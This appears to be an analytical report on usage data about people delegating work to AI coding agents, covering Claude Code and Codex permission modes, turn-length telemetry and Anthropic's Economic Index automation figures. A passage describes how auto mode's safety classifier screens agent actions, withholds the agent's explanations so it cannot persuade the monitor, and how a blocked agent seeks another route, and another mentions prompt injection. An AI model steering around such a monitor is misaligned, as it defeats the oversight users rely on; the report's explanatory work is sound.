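# What usage data show about people delegating work to AI agents

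## How people hand work to AI agents and supervise it

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. People broadly either collaborate with AI systems, staying involved in the task by iterating, checking or learning, or delegate to them, handing over a task and receiving a result with little input in between. AI developers, academic researchers and payment firms now publish data on whether people collaborate or delegate, how long agents run before a person steps in, and how often users turn off the approval requests that agents show before acting. Most of the detailed records come from coding agents, which write and repair software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

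Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. The programmer Simon Willison briefly defines an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a similar definition, which is practical because each use of a tool, or tool call, leaves a record. Researchers can therefore count and sort an agent's actions without seeing the rest of the software that a customer has built around the model.

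### One bug, three ways of working

Suppose a web application has a fault in its login code, and three of the developer's tests fail. Tests are small programs that check whether the main program does what it should.

When she uses a chatbot in a browser window, she makes every change to her program herself. A model without tools can only reply with text, as Anthropic points out in its guide to Claude Code. So she copies the error messages and the login code into the window, reads the explanation, pastes the suggested lines into her file and runs the tests again. If one still fails, she copies in the new error and repeats the process. The chatbot's maker has a record of the conversation, which researchers can sort by how involved the person was (Anthropic uses five types), but the record doesn't show whether she used the suggestion.

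With an agent, the programmer types a single instruction to fix the failing tests. Anthropic's documentation for programmers includes nearly the same example. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the login file and the test file, and edits the login file. It then runs the tests again and, once all three pass, reports that it has fixed the bug. The model chose each step based on the previous result, without the programmer specifying any of them.

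Suppose a developer uses Claude Code in Manual mode, the setting with the closest supervision. The agent reads files in her project freely but stops before it runs the tests, before it edits the code and before it runs the tests again. Each time, she sees a permission prompt, which asks her to approve that one action. In Anthropic's example, the prompt for a test run shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, `npm test`, and the question whether to proceed. She can answer yes, yes without being asked again for this kind of command, yes with a switch to a less supervised mode, or no. If she adds a comment to a refusal, the agent takes it as the reason and carries on; if she refuses without a comment, the agent usually stops working. Because the prompt shows the command and not the code it will run, the second `npm test` prompt looks the same as the first, even though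 the agent has just rewritten some of that code.

In the third version, she gives the instruction and doesn't watch the agent work. She might change a setting so that the agent no longer waits for her, then come back to a finished edit. Or the session might start without her. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* gives the example of an agent that takes the top bug from a team's list at two every morning, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it joins the main program.

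### What a turn is

Telemetry, the records a product automatically makes of how people use it, divides agent work into turns. A turn is the stretch of agent work between a user's prompt and the moment the agent stops because it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The whole login repair is one turn. Programmers' documentation uses the same word for something smaller. In Anthropic's worked example, a turn is one pass through the loop of choosing an action and reading its result, and the repair takes four. Studies of how long agents run use the first definition and measure elapsed time, so a faster model shortens a turn even if the user has handed over the same amount of work.

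### The range of permission settings

In manual mode, the agent asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Commands that only read information, such as listing a folder or searching a file, run without approval.

An allow-rule is a saved setting that lets a particular kind of command run without asking for approval. A developer creates one by choosing "don't ask again" for the test command, for example. Anthropic explains that Claude Code saves the rule to a settings file and applies it to every later session in the same repository, the folder holding the project's code and history. Permission to edit files, by contrast, lapses when the session ends. Teams can also store permission settings alongside the code, so a new colleague may inherit rules that someone else wrote. An action that ran without asking for approval may therefore reflect a decision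 made months ago or by another person.

Two other settings change when the user reviews the agent's work. With "accept edits", the agent changes files in the project without asking but still asks before most other commands. Anthropic recommends this setting to people who would rather read all the changes afterwards. In plan mode, the agent investigates and writes a plan, which the user approves before any editing starts.

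People who answer many similar approval prompts pay less attention to each one, which engineers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents auto mode as a remedy. A classifier, a second model that only judges actions, takes the user's place at the prompt. Reading files, editing inside the project and running commands under narrow allow-rules skip the classifier. Claude Code suspends broader rules, such as one that permits any Python program, because they would let the most potentially damaging commands skip it too. Everything else goes to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it. A quick first pass allows or flags each action, erring towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. When the classifier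 blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's engineers write that auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high.

Bypass mode removes nearly all permission prompts and puts no other check in their place. A few actions, such as a command to delete the user's entire home folder, still trigger a prompt. Users see a warning asking them to accept responsibility for what the agent does only the first time they start an interactive session with bypass mode enabled. Anthropic advises people to use the mode only in an isolated environment, where the agent cannot harm the computer it runs on. It also warns that the mode offers no protection against prompt injection, in which someone plants hostile instructions in a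 web page or file that the agent will read.

The same repair, followed by an attempt to put the fix on the live website, goes differently under each setting:

| Setting in Claude Code | Edit the login file | Run the tests | Deploy to the live site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Manual, with an allow-rule for the test command | Asks the user | Runs | Asks the user |
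| Accept edits | Runs | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Auto mode | Runs | Goes to the classifier | Goes to the classifier, which blocks it by default |
| Bypass mode | Runs | Runs | Runs |

"Auto-approve" covers any setting that lets actions run without a person approving each one, which includes the last three rows and, for the test command, the second. Two users who are counted as auto-approving in the same study may therefore face very different risks.

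The table does not cover scheduled runs. A cloud run happens on Anthropic's servers, even when the user's laptop is closed, and she chooses no permission mode for it. Instead, she decides beforehand which repositories and outside services to connect and how much network access to allow. The agent then acts under her name, so its messages and code changes appear as hers. Anthropic notes that some runs can still stop to wait for the user. For scheduled runs on her own machine, she can configure the permission prompts for each task, according to an earlier comparison by Anthropic.

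OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* instead separates the sandbox, which limits what Codex can reach, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask the user. In the standard preset, as of June 2026, Codex edits files and runs commands inside the project folder on its own, and asks only when it needs to change something outside the folder or use the network. The login repair would finish without a prompt if the tests needed no network access. A user can also restrict Codex to reading and forbid it to ask, which makes it a very safe agent that never shows a prompt. Claude Code has a comparable setting that refuses every action it would otherwise ask about. Codex, like Claude Code, also offers full access with no approvals. Between these extremes, Codex lets a reviewing agent answer requests in the user's place.

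### Oversight before, during and after an action

Approval is oversight before an action. It can cover one command, a class of commands or a whole plan.

Overseeing an agent while it works means watching it and, if necessary, interrupting it to stop or redirect it. In Claude Code, the user can press Escape to cancel whatever is running, or type a correction, which the agent reads when its current tool calls finish. The agent can also stop on its own to ask a question, which gives the user a chance to step in without having to look for one.

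The developer reviews the agent's work afterward by reading the changed lines, running the tests or asking a colleague to look at the pull request. In ordinary use, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent works until the model judges the task complete or needs more context, and the user then checks the result by hand. Unattended work depends most on this check. When Claude Code lists a scheduled run as having succeeded, according to Anthropic, the label means that the session ended without a reported failure, so the user has to read the transcript to find out whether the agent fixed the bug.

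Reviewing an agent's work afterwards is more useful when the user can undo what the agent did. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so the user can restore the old version, but Anthropic notes that she can't undo actions on remote systems, such as databases or live websites, this way. Checking afterwards may be enough for a login fix on her own computer, but it is too late to prevent a change to customer records.

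Data on one of these stages cannot show for certain what happens at the others. One developer might turn off every permission prompt but read each changed line, while another approves every prompt without reading it and never opens the result. The second would look like the closer supervisor in a log of permission settings. Interruption logs are also ambiguous, because a user who never interrupts may be watching closely and content with what she sees, or may not be watching at all. Review is the hardest stage to observe because much of it happens in other software. Anthropic concedes that an agent that appears to act alone may have a human reviewer later in the process whom its researchers cannot see.

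### Autonomy in use and capability

Anthropic uses "autonomy" loosely to mean how far an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. Its researchers treat autonomy as a feature of a particular deployment, "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product".

The model, the user and the product all affect how the login repair goes. The model may get the fix right at the first attempt, or stop to ask which of two fixes the developer prefers. The user decides how much to hand over (three failing tests, or the whole login system) and which setting to use. The product determines the default setting and the wording of the prompts, and also influences the model in less visible ways. Anthropic says that in auto mode, Claude Code encourages the model to keep going without asking clarifying questions. The same model working on the same bug stops three times for approval in Manual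 mode and never in bypass mode, though its ability is unchanged.

Anthropic cites other researchers who draw the same distinction. Morris and colleagues (2024) treat autonomy as a choice about deployment, separate from how well a system performs. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, runs capability tests to estimate how difficult a task a model can complete half the time, measuring difficulty by how long the task would take a human. Nobody intervenes during the tests, and nothing real is at stake. Turn length measures how long an agent actually runs, with a user who can interrupt. If an agent takes ten minutes to do a job that would take a person five hours, its turn lasts ten minutes. Subtracting one figure from the other is therefore meaningless, and Anthropic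 itself declines to draw conclusions by comparing them. People may give an agent less freedom than it could use well, or more, since bypass mode gives weak and strong models the same freedom.

### Who holds the data

The companies that build AI agents hold most of the direct records of their use. Anthropic can follow whole Claude Code sessions, and in one report it analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people. When other companies build their own agents on its models, Anthropic sees separate tool calls that it cannot reliably join into sessions. For privacy reasons, its researchers do not read the underlying material. A Claude model sorts it into categories, and the company publishes the totals. Customers can also keep their own records. OpenAI lets them export a Codex log of whether the user or a saved configuration approved each action, though the export is off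 by default.

These firms earn more when people use agents more, and they set the defaults under which their usage data are collected. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would be the starting setting on most of its subscription plans in August 2026. The firms also have a stake in regulation. In the same study that reports how users supervise Claude Code, Anthropic advises against any rule that a person must approve every action. It argues that such a rule would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that the better test is whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. The argument has force, since approving actions without reading them protects nobody, but the rule would also slow down Anthropic's own product. Other companies that sell AI products have taken a similar position. The Decoder, a technology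 news outlet, sets Anthropic's claim that models could handle more independence than users give them beside similar statements from OpenAI and from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

None of this makes the counts false. Anthropic also publishes an unflattering figure, the rate at which auto mode's classifier lets dangerous actions through. The commercial interest matters more for how the firm interprets the counts. Anthropic attributes the share of sessions that ran without prompts to users coming to trust the agent, but a changed default or an inherited allow-rule could produce the same share.

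## Conversation logs: directive use against collaborative use

Since February 2025 Anthropic has published the Economic Index, a series of reports estimating which tasks people bring to its Claude models and how much of the work they hand over. The first five editions sorted conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat website, into automation and augmentation. Augmentation was more common in every edition except that of September 2025, so delegation in chat seems to have risen for most of that year and then fallen back. The evidence for the rise and the fall is weaker than these results suggest, because Anthropic changed the model that does the sorting, and the site's users and their tasks also changed.

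### Five kinds of conversation

The first edition, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), draws on one million conversations that users of the Free and Pro plans held with Claude between 16 and 23 December 2024. It excludes business customers and everyone who reaches Claude through the API, which lets a company's own software send requests to the model.

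A tool called Clio puts a fixed set of questions about each conversation to a Claude model. The model first decides whether the conversation has any connection with an occupation. If it does, the model looks for the closest match among nearly 20,000 work tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The model also decides how the person and Claude worked together, choosing one of five types:

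| Type | Group | Example from the first edition |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | A user asks Claude to put technical documentation into a standard text format |
| Feedback loop | Automation | A user pastes in a program that gives an error, then comes back with the next error |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | A user drafts a marketing strategy with Claude and asks for concrete metrics |
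| Learning | Augmentation | A user asks how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | A user asks Claude to check the logic of a database query he has written |

Most directive conversations in that sample were requests for writing and other content, such as business emails, and some were geometry homework. Feedback loops came overwhelmingly from people writing or repairing code. Validation was the rarest type, and nearly all of it concerned translation.

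The developer who repairs her login code by copying error messages into a chat window would count as using a feedback loop, and therefore as automating, even though she runs every test and makes every change herself. Only directive use comes close to delegation, meaning handing over a task and getting back a result. Even for directive use, the logs cover only the chat. Handa and colleagues point out that they cannot see whether a user pastes Claude's answer straight into a document, rewrites it or checks it against another source, and that the true share of augmentation may therefore be higher than their figure. The labels also don't reflect the stakes, so a request to reformat a page and a request to draft a contract are both directive if the user asks once and leaves.

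### The Claude.ai series

| Conversations from | Edition | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–23 December 2024 | February 2025 | 57% | 43% |
| 4–11 August 2025 | September 2025 | about 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | January 2026 | 52% | 45% |
| 5–12 February 2026 | March 2026 | 53% | 44% |

The last two rows are based on Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), an outside summary of the March edition. Augmentation was also more common than automation in another edition, which covered conversations from February and March 2025.

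Only the first row adds up to 100%. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economics paper that reuses Anthropic's data task by task, has an extra column for a "filtered" share. For the task of giving road information to motorists, 56% of conversations were augmentation, 39% were automation and 5% were filtered. In another task, 65% were directive and 35% were filtered. The filter is probably a privacy rule, since Anthropic withholds any category with too few conversations or accounts. Without the unlabelled remainder, the February 2026 figures are roughly 55% augmentation and 45% automation, compared with 57% and 43% fourteen months earlier, so chat moved about two points towards automation over the whole period.

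*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that directive conversations grew from 27% of the total in the first sample to 39% in August 2025. Automation, which includes both directive conversations and feedback loops, rose by only about six points because feedback loops fell from around 16% to around 10%. Consistent with this shift, the share of conversations about creating new code more than doubled, from 4.1% to 8.6%, while the share about debugging and correcting errors fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. A programmer who used to paste in three errors in a row and now gets working code at the first attempt has delegated more of the job, but both patterns count as automation, so the overall figure doesn't reflect the change.

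Appel and colleagues suggest that directive use may have grown because better models need fewer corrections or because users gained confidence by using them. They add that the mix of users may have changed. They did check whether the growth came from people bringing different kinds of work, and found that directive use had grown across a wide range of occupations.

They also disclose in a footnote that Claude Sonnet 3.7 labelled the conversations for the previous edition, while Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the August ones. When the researchers had Sonnet 3.7 label the August conversations again, directive use still rose significantly, but automation came to 45% instead of 49%. That put automation two percentage points above its December 2024 level instead of six. Augmentation would probably have been ahead, since automation at 45% could lead only if more than a tenth of all conversations went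 unlabelled. Delegation overtook collaboration in only one edition, and that result seems to depend on the choice of labelling model.

The same doubt applies to the fall that followed, which The Decoder reported as users shifting back to collaboration. Automation dropped four points between August and November, the same as the gap between two Claude models judging identical conversations. Users may well have changed their habits, but if Anthropic changed the judging model again in those months, that alone could have produced much the same figures.

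Augmentation rose by one percentage point from November to February, which Anthropic attributes to validation and learning. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) also reports that personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Students in some countries were on winter break during the sample week, and new sign-ups brought in more casual users. Because the mix of users changed so much, the one-point rise doesn't show whether a typical person became more or less willing to delegate work.

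### Where feedback loops belong

The split between automation and augmentation depends heavily on whether feedback loops count as automation. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026), a study of which skills AI may make obsolete, counts them as augmentation because it treats a person refining Claude's output as collaborating with it. It reports 78.7% augmentation and 21.3% automation across 3,364 task-level patterns in Anthropic's published data, and cites this as evidence that AI mostly assists workers. Feedback loops make up 32.5 points of the augmentation figure. Counting them as automation, as Anthropic does, gives 46% augmentation and 54% automation.

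These percentages count patterns within tasks rather than conversations, so they aren't comparable with the Claude.ai series. They do show that the phrase "most use is collaborative" means little unless the writer lists what they counted. Neither classification is plainly wrong, because a programmer who relays error messages takes part in every round, but mostly by passing information between Claude and the machine that runs the code.

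Anthropic's description of the feedback loop type has also changed. In the first edition, the feedback came from the environment, for example from a program that failed. Appel and colleagues wrote more loosely of users giving feedback "as needed". By the June 2026 edition, Anthropic's example was someone who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. That looks like what the first edition called task iteration, whose example was a user asking for a better version of a marketing plan. If the classifier's instructions changed along with the examples, some conversations that would once have counted as augmentation now count as automation, even though people are using Claude in the same way.

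Human checks of the labels have been limited. Handa and colleagues examined 150 conversations on which users had sent feedback, because Anthropic's privacy policy allows researchers to open those. They judged the model's label to be the best available in 136 of them (90.7%). The sample is small enough that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 95%, and the researchers acknowledge that people who send feedback may not be typical users. They also assessed labels the model had already picked, and it is easier to agree with a suggested answer than to arrive at it independently. Labelling errors would not create a trend if one model did all the labelling, but they could if the model changed, because two models can make different mistakes.

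### Longer-standing users delegate less in chat

The March 2026 edition compares people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. Business Data Solutions reproduces the full breakdown of their conversations in the sample week:

| Type | Newer users | Users of six months or more |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 38.1% | 29.4% |
| Feedback loop | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| Task iteration | 24.5% | 28.2% |
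| Learning | 21.3% | 24.7% |
| Validation | 4.4% | 5.6% |

Automation made up half of newer users' conversations and about 42% of longer-standing users', and directive use accounted for all of the difference. In 2025, Anthropic had suggested instead that automated use might be typical of experienced, sophisticated users.

The most experienced users were less directive than newcomers, which also counts against the idea that people delegated more in 2025 because experience had taught them to trust Claude. If that were the reason, the most experienced users should be the most directive, at least in chat. An influx of newcomers could have raised directive use, but the effect of tenure is too weak to explain much of the rise. At the rates in the table, newcomers' share of all conversations would have to grow by more than 20 points to raise the automation figure by two.

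Anthropic acknowledges limits to this comparison. It covers different people in a single week rather than following the same people over time, so it leaves out those who signed up a year ago and gave up on Claude. The earliest users may also have been more technical from the start. Anthropic did run regressions that compare newer and longer-standing users within the same narrow task and control for country and model, but these measure how often conversations succeeded, as judged by Claude. The gap in directive use is a simple difference between averages, and 49% of the longer-standing users' conversations were for their jobs, against 42% of the newer users'.

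Differences between countries point the same way. Appel and colleagues estimated how much automation each country would show if its users delegated each kind of task at the worldwide rate. They used this estimate to adjust each country's automation for its mix of tasks, and they adjusted its Claude use per person for the same mix. After these adjustments, countries with more Claude use per person used it less for automation, and this relationship accounted for about two fifths of the remaining variation between countries. The researchers found the result somewhat counterintuitive and could only speculate about cultural and economic explanations.

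Logs can also contain activity that doesn't reflect the choices of ordinary users. When Appel and colleagues investigated Utah's unusually high usage, they found signs of possible coordinated abuse, including a much higher directive score than average. They ran checks and concluded that this activity did not drive their results.

### Coding leaves the chat window

Long-standing users may look collaborative in chat partly because they have moved the work they delegate to other tools. A developer who now has Claude Code fix her bugs may keep Claude.ai for questions and drafts she wants to talk through.

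In April 2025, soon after Claude Code's release, Anthropic compared about 500,000 coding interactions on Claude Code and Claude.ai. Its classifier labelled 79% of those on Claude Code as automation, against 49% on Claude.ai. The models and both products have changed so much since then that these percentages are out of date. The direction of the gap still matters because coding has kept moving towards Claude Code, where people delegated more. According to Anthropic's March 2026 report, the share of computing and mathematical tasks in API traffic, much of which now comes from Claude Code, grew by 14% after August 2025, while their share on Claude.ai shrank by 18%.

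When coding tasks move from chat to Claude Code, the automation share in chat can fall even as people delegate more overall. Suppose people bring 100 tasks to Claude, all in chat, and 40 of them are coding. Half of the coding tasks and 40% of the others are automation, for a total of 44. Then half of the coding tasks move to Claude Code, where 80% count as automation. Claude Code now has 20 tasks, 16 of them automation, and chat has 80, 34 of them automation. The automation share in chat has fallen from 44% to 42.5%, while the total across both products has risen from 44 tasks to 50. If programmers mostly move tasks they were already delegating, so that 15 of the 20 were automation in chat, the chat share falls to about 36% and the total rises to 45.

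The automation share in chat could therefore fall while delegation grew overall, but it is harder to establish that this happened. Coding's move out of chat would lower the share only if the coding conversations that left were more automated than the ones that stayed. Anthropic describes the departing work as "augmentative usage", and if that is right, its departure would have raised the share. Feedback loops also fit this explanation poorly. Coding dominated them in the first sample, so they should have become less common as coding left, but they made up about 12% of chat conversations in February 2026, no less than in August. Directive use shrank instead. Coding's move may account for some of the fall in the chat figure, but there is no good evidence that it accounts for most of it.

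People outside Anthropic cannot calculate the combined share for chat and the API from these samples, because Anthropic takes a million conversations from each, regardless of their actual volumes.

### Automation through the API

Appel and colleagues first examined API traffic in the September 2025 edition, labelling 77% of it as automation and 12% as augmentation. Automation was more common than augmentation in 97% of work tasks in the API traffic, compared with 47% of tasks on Claude.ai. Augmentation's share of conversations in the same edition was also 47%, but that is a separate measure.

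Much of the gap between the products comes from how people reach the model. When a company's program calls Claude, it supplies the context and passes the answer to a customer or to other software, often with nobody present to collaborate. The company chose to delegate when it built the program, so users don't make that choice with each request. According to Anthropic, two such uses at least doubled their share between November 2025 and February 2026. One was sales work, such as researching possible customers and drafting cold emails, and the other was monitoring markets and proposing investments.

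Yet in the same edition Anthropic reports that automation in API traffic "decreased sharply". The main text gives neither the size of the fall nor a cause, and refers readers to a chart in an appendix. The fall is unlikely to mean that businesses were taking work back from Claude. Anthropic also writes that API workflows are far more likely to be directive than chats are, and its summary describes the rise in API augmentation as slight. Most of the share that automation lost must therefore have gone to traffic classed as neither automation nor augmentation, which was already 11% in August 2025.

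The growth of Claude Code could plausibly explain the fall. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small API calls, and Anthropic's classifier labels each call as a separate task. During the login repair, the agent would send one request after reading the failing tests, another after opening the login file, and so on. A request for the next step may not show a person either handing over a task or collaborating on one. PPC Land, a trade news site, also attributes the fall to how the classifier sorts workflows. Anthropic has not confirmed this in the main text, but it is much harder to believe that software with no one at the keyboard suddenly became collaborative.

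### The June 2026 edition

Among other changes, the next edition replaced samples covering about seven days with daily sampling of conversations and monthly figures. Anthropic's own data show why. Personal use in chat rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and on 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A single week can easily include an event like that. Continuous sampling is the better method, but it makes the older figures harder to compare with the new ones.

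Anthropic also merged chat with Cowork, its agent for general office work, under the heading "Claude conversations". Asking Cowork to assemble a report from a folder of files means supervising an agent, which differs from talking to a chatbot. A change in the merged figure could therefore come from people behaving differently or from Cowork's growth. The main text of the June edition gives no overall split between automation and augmentation, so the headline series stops at February 2026. It uses a person's share of automated sessions mainly to interpret the answers to a new survey of users. The June edition is the most recent, as Anthropic's dashboard for the Index lists 26 June 2026 as its last update.

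Instead of the split, the June edition relies on a score from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme") for how much Claude decides for itself. Anthropic (2026) introduced the score in January, in *Economic primitives*, as one of several measures that it obtains by asking Claude about each transcript. Business Data Solutions records that the average on Claude.ai rose from 3.38 to 3.41 between November 2025 and February 2026. This small difference is statistically significant because each sample has a million conversations. The split moved in the opposite direction over the same months, with augmentation rising by a point.

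Both can be true because directive use reflects how fully a user hands over a task, and autonomy reflects how much Claude decides. Anthropic gives "translate this document" as an example of a directive request, but translations are among the outputs with the lowest autonomy because the original text settles most of the answer. A user can also spend an hour refining a game with Claude, staying involved throughout, and the game is still a high-autonomy output. Similarly, users of six months or more were nearly nine points less directive than newer users, but their autonomy scores were almost identical, 3.40 against 3.42.

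Claude Code scored higher than chat and Cowork in 26 of the 31 types of output that Anthropic shows, and 0.37 points higher on average. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest from Claude Code users asking for different things. The gap remains when the same model serves both products. For blog posts, the median conversation in chat or Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single prompt from the user.

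The score also has weaknesses, since Claude again does the scoring and a step from 3 to 4 has no fixed meaning outside the scale. But the blog posts suggest that the old series missed a lot. A reader of the chat figures would conclude that people write together with Claude, while users of a different product were asking once and waiting for the result.

### Asking and doing in ChatGPT

OpenAI's data point to a different trend over roughly the same period. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming et al., 2025) used a language model to sort messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans by what the user wanted. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages and wanted ChatGPT to do something, such as produce a draft, a plan or a piece of code, in 40%. In the remaining 11%, they expressed something without clearly requesting either. Among messages about work, requests to do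 something were the largest category at 56%, and most of those concerned writing.

Doing is not the same as delegation, because the researchers classified single messages. A request for an email and a fifth request to shorten it both count as doing. Anthropic's classifier, which labels whole conversations, would probably call that exchange task iteration. Asking overlaps with Anthropic's learning type but also includes everyday advice. The 40% figure for doing therefore cannot be matched to Anthropic's figures for automation.

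The trends are easier to compare than the levels, and they differ. In ChatGPT, asking grew faster than doing in the year to mid-2025, while directive use on Claude.ai rose from 27% to 39%. If better models or growing trust were leading chatbot users in general to delegate more, one would expect doing to grow faster than asking in ChatGPT too. But the two services have very different users. Only about 4% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, while 36% of Claude.ai conversations in August 2025 involved computing and mathematical tasks. The growth in directive use on Claude.ai may therefore be specific to Anthropic's users or to how Anthropic measured it.

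## Agent telemetry: how much work each instruction hands over

Conversation logs can show that a person asked once and waited for the result, as Claude Code users typically did with blog posts, but they show much less about how much work the request set off. Researchers have used coding agents' records to measure how long an agent ran, how many actions it took, who made the decisions and how long the same job would have taken a person. Most instructions hand over little work, but the largest ones grew quickly between late 2025 and mid-2026. Staff at the AI companies hand over far more work than other users do.

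### How long a turn lasts

In Anthropic's data on interactive Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds in the months before February 2026. Nearly all percentiles below the 99th were also stable.

The longest turns did get longer. In Anthropic's data, the seven-day average of the 99.9th percentile turn length (the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

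Anthropic links the steady median to the product's growth, because newcomers are inexperienced and less likely to give Claude much freedom. Their short turns could offset longer ones among established users. It is just as possible that most requests are small whoever makes them, since even experts sometimes ask what a function does or tell the agent to rerun the tests. Anthropic concedes that it can measure only the combined effect of these influences.

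The 99.9th percentile of turn length fell from mid-January, and Anthropic puts it at about 42 minutes elsewhere in the same study. The company suggests that people came back from the winter holiday with narrower work tasks in place of hobby projects, and that new users changed the mix, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. The new users alone could have lowered the figure, even if nobody changed how they worked. If they produced as many turns as the existing users, and none of those turns were long, the 99.9th percentile of all turns would equal the 99.8th percentile of the existing users' turns, which is a shorter time. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reads Anthropic's chart as showing a rebound after the company released its Opus 4.6 model in February.

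The same doubt applies to the rise, because a few heavy users can move a figure that depends on one turn in a thousand. Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth across model releases, which is relevant to whether better models caused it.

Even for a single user, turn length is an unreliable measure of how much work she has delegated. A faster model shortens turns, as do subagents, which are extra agents that work on parts of a job in parallel. A slow test suite lengthens them. The record of a 40-minute turn also doesn't show whether the user was approving each command or had turned off approval prompts and stepped away.

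A turn also ends when Claude stops to ask a question, which it does more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, is to offer a choice between approaches. Claude stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. A large job can therefore appear in the data as several medium-length turns separated by questions, while a trivial change followed by a slow test run appears as one long turn.

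### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the study mentioned earlier, examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A Claude model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, and credited each one to the user or to Claude. It also sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

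In the login repair, the developer decides that the three failing tests must pass. If she adds that the agent mustn't alter the tests, that is another planning decision she makes. Claude then decides to read the login file first and chooses where to make the edit and which command to run. She has delegated mostly execution, which was the usual pattern across the sessions.

Crediting a decision to either the developer or Claude is hard when both contributed, such as when Claude proposes two fixes and the developer picks one. Choices that Claude makes by default, without mentioning them, may not be counted. Measuring the share of decisions each side makes also gives every decision equal weight, so choosing a variable name can count as much as choosing to rewrite a database table.

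Anthropic checked some of the study's other labels against telemetry, and more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. But telemetry doesn't record who made a decision, so it can't be used to check the 70% and 20% figures in the same way. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agree with a stronger model on the majority of sessions, and warns that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be treated as correct. The exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between them is wide enough that a moderate amount of error wouldn't close it.

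### Actions per prompt

In the same study, each user prompt led Claude to take about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users kept more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. About 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt, and about one in 2,300 averaged more than 500. Since a typical session had around four exchanges, roughly one session in 250 would include a turn at least as long as the 99.9th percentile.

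Claude also rated how expert each user seemed at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. The rating concerns the task, so an accountant who has never written Python counts as an expert if she specifies exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches the case it gets wrong. A prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output in novice sessions, and about 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions.

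Much of that gap comes from differences in what novices and experts were doing. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 40% more actions, compared with 140% more in the raw figures.

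Much of the remaining difference may come from how people write prompts. A precise instruction raises the expertise rating and also gives Claude more to do before it needs to ask anything, so the study doesn't establish that experts trust the agent more. Its results are also compatible with the pattern on Claude.ai, where longer-standing users were less directive than newcomers, because a person can brief an agent in detail, let it take a dozen actions and then review its work closely. The larger handovers didn't go with worse results. By Anthropic's strictest measure, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of novice sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher.

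The jobs seem to have grown larger over the seven months. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while sessions spent operating software, writing documents or analysing data became more common. Anthropic also estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%. The company calls these estimates coarse and uses them mainly for comparisons over time, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

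### Requests that would take a person a day

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the size of a request directly. They studied how people on personal plans, people on business plans and OpenAI's own staff used Codex. All six researchers either work for OpenAI or did the research as its paid contractors.

A small language model, gpt-5-mini, read conversations and estimated how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need to do the same task without AI. It was instructed to leave out waiting time, approvals and the agent's own running time. The sample was 0.1% of personal accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of these users who sent at least one request estimated to take a person an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. The share who sent at least one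 request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

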